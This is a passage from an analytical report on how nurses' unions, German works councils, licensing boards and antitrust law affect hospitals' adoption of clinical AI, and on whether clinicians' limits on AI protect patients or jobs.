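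Even a strong claim can take too long to resolve. Nearly five months after Montefiore's nurses lost their positions, there was no known ruling on either grievance. Slow procedures favor whoever has already acted, whether that is an employer or a state. South Carolina's ban stayed in force while Opternative waited more than nine years for a final ruling on it. Nurses would gain more from a clause that kept their jobs in place until an arbitrator ruled than from one that promised a meeting.

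Union contracts leave out most clinicians, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have given workers without a union some protection for overriding AI. Licensing laws apply more widely, but they have little effect on someone who describes a panic attack to ChatGPT, which even the Illinois Act probably permits. If more people seek help this way, clinicians could influence a shrinking share of care even if they win every dispute with their employers.

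### Works councils in German hospitals

Some of these failures result from American labor law. German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001) gives the council its rights, so it doesn't have to win them in bargaining.

Section 90 requires the employer to inform the council in good time about planned changes to working methods, including the use of AI, and to discuss their effects on employees. Section 80(3) lets the council bring in an outside expert when it needs one. The employer can dispute that need on most subjects, but the law treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays for the expert, though the two sides still have to agree on the details.

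The council's strongest right, in section 87(1) no. 6, covers technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behavior or performance. An employer may introduce such equipment, including software, only if the council agrees, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides, so the employer can't impose its last offer as an American employer may at an impasse. The board can also approve the system on terms the council dislikes, so the council has no permanent veto.

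Germany's Federal Labor Court applies this right to any equipment suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* A sepsis alert that recorded which nurse dismissed it would probably qualify, even if managers promised never to look at the records. The hospital would then need an agreement on who could see them and for what purpose. Nobody has to prove that the alert is AI for this right to apply, although the automatic right to an expert does depend on that.

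Rom and Massolle's *Neugründung eines Gesamt- und Konzernbetriebsrats* (2025) describes how this worked at Schön Klinik, a private hospital group with about 14,000 employees. In 2020 the group announced that it would move some 1,800 non-medical staff into a separate company. It also planned a computer system that could monitor performance and behavior. Management gave the new company's works council a draft agreement on the system, then withdrew it, arguing that only a council for the whole group could sign. No such council existed, so the hospitals' works councils set one up within six weeks, in June 2021.

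The law gave these councils a strong position, but they had to organize to use it. Their leaders faced written warnings and travel restrictions. They took many disputes to the labor court in Munich and won most of them. Relations improved after a new head of personnel began sharing information earlier. Rom and Massolle rely heavily on the works council's account and do not report whether the council and the employer ever signed an agreement on the system, which they don't describe as AI.

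The councils had less success with the restructuring. Talks at every site ended in arbitration, and the councils felt that management had made no substantial changes. The right over monitoring would not have protected Montefiore's nurses either, because it doesn't let a council reject software for replacing staff.

German law also does not guarantee staff a say in which product the employer buys. Böckler Impuls' *Mitbestimmen bei der Softwareauswahl* (2024) summarizes a study by the sociologist Philipp Staab and two colleagues of an unusually digitized church hospital. Staff representatives there help choose software from the start, and the hospital introduces new systems only by consensus. A written agreement bars managers from using digital systems to monitor performance. An intensive care nurse told the researchers that the software documented her work but did not control her.

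Staff at church hospitals have a representative body with weaker rights than a works council, but management at the hospital studied voluntarily involved it in choosing software. The researchers want the law to give all works councils the same role. Kaiser's unions wanted much the same thing when they asked for involvement at "inception". The case suggests that early involvement can work when managers want it. How often they want it is unclear from one hospital, which the researchers chose for its advanced technology.

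*Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Covington, warns that these rights may significantly affect the timing of their AI projects and how they deploy the systems. It does not measure how long delays last or whether the resulting systems are better.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

American federal employees bargain under a different statute from private hospital workers, and that statute lets the president exclude an agency on national security grounds. President Trump excluded the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, in March 2025. On August 6 the department ended its contracts with five unions for most of the employees they represented. National Nurses United was one of the five, according to *White House terminates most VA union contracts* in Becker's Hospital Review.

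The Dispute Index's *VA union contract terminations and the AFGE lawsuit over its contract* (2026) reports that the number of Department of Veterans Affairs employees in bargaining units fell from about 375,000 to about 7,000, by the department's count. Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, said that the unions too often fought against veterans' interests while protecting bad workers. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), whose contract covered about 300,000 people, sued, arguing that the department was retaliating because the union had publicly opposed its policies.

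In March 2026 a federal judge in Rhode Island, Melissa DuBose, ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to restore its contract with the American Federation of Government Employees. Thirteen days later the department terminated the contract again, and she ruled that this did not comply with her order. The department restored it in April, along with the contracts of five other unions. In May an appeals court left her injunction in place but held that she could not require the department to keep processing pending grievances. A VA nurse with a complaint about software might therefore have had no way to get it heard, even under a valid contract.

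The dispute then turned to the contract's three-year term, which ended on August 8. AFGE says a clause keeps the contract in force until the two sides agree on a new one. Judge DuBose agreed, but on October 2 the appeals court suspended her order without deciding what the clause meant. The department told the union on October 10 that it considered the contract expired for everyone except police officers, firefighters and security guards.

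On November 20 the judge said the department was "subverting" her order (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: VA is “subverting” court order in union case*). But she said she could not modify the injunction, because its scope was central to the department's appeal. For now, the department recognizes no contract for most of the employees AFGE's contract covered.

For much of the time since August 2025, even a well-drafted AI clause in a VA union contract would have done little for the nurses it covered. They still had their state licenses and their profession's ethics codes, but neither gives them a say in what software the department buys.

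### Counting clauses and counting effects

Researchers know more about what union contracts contain than about what their technology clauses have changed. These clauses were common enough before ChatGPT that *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) sorted them into types, including joint committees of the kind Kaiser later adopted. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), a public, searchable inventory, collects provisions from more than 175 of the over 500 contracts Kresge reviewed. That is about a third, but the inventory is a reference tool, and this share is not an estimate of the national rate.

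In a 2025 survey of union members, about 38 percent said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The survey covered all industries, and the provisions it counted would include a clause on tracking warehouse workers but perhaps not one on software that reads scans. Some members may also not know what their contract contains. Equitable Growth notes that there are no comprehensive data on how many American union members such contracts cover.

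Neither the inventory nor the survey can show whether a clause led a hospital to reject a tool, buy a different one or keep more nurses. The unions and employers in the disputes above don't appear to have published data on this either. It is also unclear how often nurses have used their override clauses, or whether patients did better when nurses used them. The study of appointment software at Kaiser's Oregon clinics measured results, but because every clinic got the software, it could not show whether worker involvement made Kaiser more or less likely to adopt it.

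The hardest effect to measure is a hospital's decision not to buy a product. Suppose a hospital is considering triage software, and its lawyers say that the nurses' contract requires a review first. The executives decide to spend the money on new beds. No one files a grievance or issues a press release, and the union may never learn that the hospital was considering the software. If a researcher asked later, the executives might truthfully say that the beds were more urgent. The review requirement may have determined their choice or had no influence on it.

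Comparing hospitals with and without AI clauses in their union contracts would not reliably show how much the clauses affect AI use. Unions have more reason to demand a clause where management already plans to use AI, so hospitals with clauses could have more AI than others even if every clause slowed its adoption. Unions may also influence hospitals where they have no members. Consultants already warn employers that unions use concerns about AI to recruit, and a manager who wants to avoid a union drive might postpone an unpopular tool. Comparing such hospitals with unionized ones would then miss part of the unions' effect. Licensing laws raise a similar difficulty, because a company launching a therapy chatbot can choose to avoid Illinois.

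Contract expiry dates could allow a fairer test. Hospitals and unions usually set these dates years in advance, for reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher could compare hospitals whose contracts came up for renewal in 2025, when unions had begun to demand AI clauses, with similar unionized hospitals that were not due to bargain until 2027. If the first group then adopted clinical AI more slowly, or kept more nurses after adopting it, the clauses would be a likely cause. The test would require a record of which AI tools each hospital used and when.

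## Patient protection or job protection

Showing that a union clause or a licensing law slowed the use of AI would not show whom the delay helped. Clinicians may limit AI to protect patients, who cannot judge the quality of care themselves (the public-protection account), or mainly to protect their own jobs and incomes (the self-interest account). Their demands are better evidence than their stated motives, because most would sincerely say they were thinking of patients, and because a rule meant to keep patients safe should look different from one meant to keep competitors out.

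### Five questions to ask of a demand

| Question | If the aim is to protect patients | If the aim is to protect jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it tied to a measured risk? | It covers uses of AI that trials or error reports show to be dangerous | It covers uses that compete with members, however safe |
| Would it lapse if the system proved as safe as a clinician? | Yes | No |
| Does it bind clinicians' own use of AI? | Yes, since a bad recommendation hurts a patient whoever passes it on | No, only competitors and employers |
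| Who is exempt? | People and products that pose little risk | Members, and groups that don't compete with them |
| Who pays for it? | Clinicians bear part of the cost | Patients, insurers, employers or rival companies bear all of it |

The question about lapsing best separates the two accounts, because once software is as safe as a clinician, a rule against it does little for patients' safety but still protects jobs. The question about cost is the weakest, because nearly every safety rule costs someone other than the person requesting it. No single answer is conclusive. For example, a union may leave an expiry condition out of a clause because it will renegotiate the whole contract in three years anyway.

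### How the main cases come out

| Demand | Measured risk? | Would it lapse? | Binds clinicians' own use? | Who is exempt | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia professional on site for Sedasys | Yes, from the company's trial | Yes, on the FDA's terms | No | Anesthesia professionals giving propofol themselves | Clinics and insurers |
| South Carolina's ban on prescriptions from online eye tests | No | No | Yes, but in-person practices lose nothing | Most other telemedicine | People who wear lenses |
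| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Partly | No | Yes | Clergy, peer supporters, self-help products | People without a therapist; therapists, a little |
| Triage by licensed clinicians at Kaiser | Partly: over 70 incidents, but no rate | Not as stated | No | Software that assists a clinician | Kaiser, and perhaps patients waiting for treatment |
| Suspension of Utah's prescription pilot | Partly: named drugs, but no rate | Unclear | No | Doctors who approve refills | Patients without a doctor |

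South Carolina's eye-test law fits the self-interest account most closely. The court that upheld it cited no evidence that online renewals led to fewer eye exams. The law applies to eye doctors, but an optometrist who already examines every patient in person loses nothing by obeying it.

Illinois's ban is harder to classify. It probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, despite serious allegations of harm, and a law written purely to protect patients probably would. Yet it also forbids therapists to use software that detects emotions, which is a loss to the profession. That restriction could still protect jobs if the software saves clinician hours, but job protection doesn't explain why the law exempts clergy and peer supporters, who offer troubled people an alternative to a therapist.

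The Sedasys restriction does best on the first two questions, though the FDA wrote the conditions for lifting it and the anesthesiologists had wanted the agency to refuse approval. In Utah, the medical board objected to the software refilling prescriptions but not to the refills that many doctors approve with little review.

Clauses that let nurses override alerts are hard to explain as self-interest, because the freedom to disregard an alert saves few jobs. The clause requiring Montefiore to meet about staff reductions caused by AI is largely job protection, because it applies however well the software works. That is a legitimate aim, since defending members' jobs is a large part of a union's purpose, but the clause is not evidence that the software is unsafe.

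### Nurse practitioners and the rule that doesn't lapse

No AI product in these disputes has yet proved as safe as a clinician across ordinary practice, which is the condition in the second question. But doctors have faced a similar challenge from nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Some states let them work independently, while others require a doctor to supervise or collaborate with them.

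*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used these differences between states to study how the restrictions affect wages, hours, prices and quality. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, which suggests that the two compete for some of the same work. Insurance claims showed that stricter rules raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine checkup, by 3 to 16 percent. The paper found no evidence that the rules affected outcomes that might reflect quality or safety.

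That result counts against the public-protection account, but it has limits. Serious harm is rare at a checkup for a healthy child, so a study of such visits is weak evidence about patients with several illnesses. The effect on prices probably carries over to AI, since software can cost less than any clinician, but the finding on safety does not. A nurse practitioner can lose her license, and her mistakes affect her own patients, whereas a fault in widely used software can recur with every patient who has the same condition.

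The American Medical Association (AMA) still opposes bills that would let other professions do more of what doctors do. According to its *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025), state legislatures defeated more than 150 such bills that year. At least 50 bills concerned nurse practitioners, and 33 of those failed outright. According to the AMA's *April 24, 2026* (2026) update, bills to remove doctors' involvement in nurse practitioners' work failed in six states in the first months of 2026, and New Jersey passed one. Some of the six states had rejected similar bills the year before. The AMA lobbied against these bills, but its tally doesn't show how many would have failed without its lobbying.

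Some of the laws that do pass lift restrictions on clinicians after a set number of hours. Oklahoma lets nurse practitioners prescribe without supervision after 6,240 supervised hours, and New Jersey lets those in primary or behavioral care do so after 5,000 hours of practice. In South Dakota, a bill on physician assistants first required 2,080 hours of collaboration, and lawmakers raised the number to 6,000. Because the number nearly tripled during negotiations, it looks more like a political compromise than a measurement of when a physician assistant becomes safe.

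Doctors have evidence of their own, though it concerns access to care more than safety. Florida lets certain nurse practitioners work without supervision if they provide primary care. A study led by the family physician Rebekah Bernard found that 59 percent of those the researchers reached were working outside primary care, according to *AMA Scope of Practice Summit Highlights New Research on Independent NP Practice* (2026), a report from Pennsylvania's medical society, PAMED. If the same is true elsewhere, unsupervised practice may help people who can't find a family doctor less than its supporters promise.

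Professions also change sides depending on whose work is at stake. South Carolina's optometrists and doctors worked together against the online eye test. But in 2025, optometrists in 15 states, including South Carolina, sought the right to operate on eyes or inject them. The AMA opposed the bills as a threat to patients, and South Carolina's was among those defeated.

The AMA has given two answers on whether limits on AI should lapse, and one is categorical. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal to its delegates, called for model laws against using AI as a substitute for a doctor in prescribing or managing care, and against letting the national federation of medical boards clear the way for licensing AI "providers". In June 2026 delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA. The AMA's *Who can be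 licensed as a physician?* covers a policy that makes AI ineligible for a physician's license. In a framework released in August, the association also insisted that doctors remain central to care, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

The other answer leaves room for the limits to loosen. In October the AMA published a framework under which agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, similarly wrote about Utah's prescription pilot that doctors must be able to trust that someone has "rigorously evaluated" such systems first, as quoted by Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. If evidence can earn AI some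 authority, the association will eventually have to specify how much evidence each level of authority requires. Its record on nurse practitioners gives some reason to doubt that it will do so readily.

### When antitrust law reaches a licensing board

Unlike a professional association, which can lobby freely, a licensing board exercises state power. In 2015, the Supreme Court decided a case in which North Carolina's dental board had used that power against its members' competitors (FindLaw).

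North Carolina's dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 other businesses were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers. The board, eight of whose ten members had earned substantial fees from whitening, sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers or their suppliers to stop, often with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also advised shopping malls to consider expelling whitening kiosks. The newcomers left the market. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found "a wealth of evidence" that the procedure was safe when non-dentists did it.

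A state's own acts are immune from federal antitrust law. A board can share this immunity, but if people who practice the profession control its decisions, the state must have a clear policy of limiting competition in that field and must actively supervise what the board does. Supervision means that an official who doesn't work in that market reviews the substance of the decision and can veto or change it. It doesn't count as supervision if an official could have stepped in but never did. The dental board did not argue that anyone had supervised it.

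A board that loses immunity is subject to the ordinary antitrust rules, and someone still has to show that it restrained trade unreasonably, as the FTC did here. North Carolina's board could have avoided the problem by suing the whitening businesses, which would have left the decision to a judge, or by proposing a formal rule for an independent state commission to review. California's AB 1979 takes the first route for AI by letting licensing boards ask a court for an order.

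The justices did not accuse the dentists of bad faith, but Justice Kennedy wrote that when people regulate their own market, "established ethical standards may blend with private anticompetitive motives" in ways they may not notice. The legal test therefore depends on who sits on the board and who checks its work, so a judge doesn't have to determine the members' motives.

### Strikes, unions and patients' health

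Researchers have directly studied whether union pressure is good for patients. The evidence least favorable to unions concerns strikes. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examined two decades of nurses' strikes in New York State, comparing patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times and with patients at other hospitals in the region. Deaths in the hospital were 18.3 percent higher among those admitted during a strike, and readmissions within 30 days were 5.7 percent higher.

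An earlier version of the study (Gruber and Kleiner 2010) put the increase in deaths slightly higher, at 19.4 percent. It covered 50 strikes at 43 hospitals. The normal death rate was 1.86 percent, and Gruber and Kleiner estimated that 138 of the 38,228 patients admitted during strikes, or about one in 277, died because of the strikes. These patients were no sicker than usual on any measure the researchers had. The effect appeared mainly in patients who needed a lot of nursing. In the 13 strikes where the hospital was known to have hired replacement nurses, admissions stayed about the same, but deaths rose by about as much as in the other strikes.

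The result about replacements supports nurses' frequent argument that a qualified stranger cannot fully replace a nurse who knows the ward. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a strike removes most of a hospital's regular nurses at once, while software usually takes over one task at a time and leaves the nurses in place. More than half of the strikes took place in 1990 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to Montefiore's month-long strike in 2026. But if strikes are still dangerous, winning an AI clause by striking puts patients at risk.

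Strikes are rare, but a union may affect care every day. In *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2014) studied California hospitals between 1996 and 2005, comparing 39 where nurses voted for a union with 11 where the union lost. They used 13 outcomes that depend on nursing, such as pressure ulcers, infections and deaths in the hospital. After the vote, the unionized hospitals did better on 12 of the 13.

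Only two of those differences were statistically significant once the researchers allowed for each hospital's existing trend, one in metabolic crises such as diabetic shock and the other in disorders of the central nervous system, including delirium and depression. The change in deaths was too small to rule out chance. A combined index of all 13 outcomes did improve significantly, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation, mostly in the year of the vote and the year after. Eleven hospitals are also a small comparison group.

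An older comparison, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, found that the death rate among heart-attack patients was 5.5 percent lower in California hospitals with unionized nurses. But it compared different hospitals, not the same hospitals before and after a union vote, so the unionized hospitals may have been better for other reasons. Dube and colleagues also cite a study of nursing homes that found unions had no effect on quality.

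Dube and colleagues could not determine why care improved, and how much of this applies to AI depends on the reason. If nurses with a union speak up more readily about hazards, they may well do the same about a faulty sepsis alert. If higher pay kept experienced nurses from leaving, the finding supports paying nurses more and has little bearing on an AI clause. These votes took place long before the AI clauses described earlier, so the research can't show that those clauses help patients.

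### A screening example with invented numbers

Whether a limit on AI protects patients can also depend on how many patients clinicians have time to see. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people contact a clinic and 50 of them are at high risk. Clinicians catch 95 percent of the high-risk people they screen, but they have time to screen only 700 people. If those 700 are typical, they include 35 high-risk people, and the clinicians find about 33. Software catches only 80 percent, but it screens everyone and finds 40.

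The clinicians are better at screening than the software, but they miss more cases because they never reach 300 people in the group. They detect 95 percent of the cases they screen, so they would have to screen more than about 84 percent of the group to beat the software, which finds 40 of the 50 cases, or 80 percent. They could also choose better whom to screen. If referral letters helped them reach 45 of the 50 cases, they would find about 43 without working any faster.

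False alarms change the comparison again, because a tool that finds more high-risk patients can still leave fewer of them with timely care. If clinicians wrongly flag 5 percent of the low-risk people they screen and the software wrongly flags 20 percent, the clinicians raise about 33 false alarms and the software raises 190. If the clinic has only 100 urgent appointments and fills them at random from the software's 230 alerts, about 17 high-risk people get one. The clinicians flagged only 66 people, so all 33 high-risk people they found would get one.

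The clinic could also combine the two by having the software screen everyone and clinicians screen the 230 people it flags. The clinicians would confirm 38 of the 40 high-risk people in that group and clear all but about ten of the others. They would still have time to screen 470 of the 770 people the software didn't flag.

| Design | High-risk people found | False alarms | Screenings by clinicians |
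|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians only | 33 | 33 | 700 |
| Software only | 40 | 190 | 0 |
| Software first, clinicians check its alerts | 38 | 10 | 230 |
| The same, and clinicians screen 470 others | 44 | 33 | 700 |

The last two rows show that patients' interests only partly coincide with protecting clinicians' jobs. With the software and a third of the clinician time, the clinic finds more high-risk people than clinicians did alone, so a manager could cut two-thirds of the screening hours and truthfully report an improvement. Keeping those hours would find about six more high-risk people. A union would be right to argue that patients benefit from keeping the jobs, but wrong to argue that the clinic should do without the software.

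The calculation assumes that clinicians catch the people the software missed as often as they catch anyone else. They may not, because someone who hides suicidal thoughts from a questionnaire may also hide them from a therapist, and the gain from keeping the clinicians would then be smaller. In the dispute over triage at Kaiser, neither the union nor the company appears to have published the figures needed for such a calculation.

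### Being right for selfish reasons

A demand can look self-interested on all five questions and still be correct. Anesthesiologists had a financial interest in propofol, and they were right about its dangers. People with something to lose often look hardest for a rival's faults. North Carolina's dentists had a similar financial interest, but the evidence on whitening contradicted their claims. Self-interest is a reason to check a claim carefully against the facts.

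The same questions apply to employers and software companies, which also have money at stake. Kaiser saves clinician time when clerks and questionnaires do the triage. It has not publicly committed to bringing the clinicians back if a study shows that the new system misses more patients at risk. Doctronic's advertised 99 percent match with doctors' treatment plans comes from a study that its founders helped write. A regulator who discounts a union's evidence because of the union's interest should discount the company's evidence for the same reason.

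The question about measured risk is also somewhat unfair to clinicians. They often see failures before anyone has counted them, and the hospital or the software company usually holds the data needed to count them. Members of Utah's boards questioned particular drugs on Doctronic's list when nobody had reported a serious injury. If they had waited for an error rate, patients might have been harmed in the meantime.

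But early warnings can be wrong, and a therapist who sees only the patients a system failed will tend to overestimate how often it fails. Her report is a good reason to measure how often the system fails, and perhaps to pause a risky use in the meantime, but it can't replace the measurement. Before any test of Kaiser's online questionnaire, for example, the company and the union could each write down how many missed patients would change its position.
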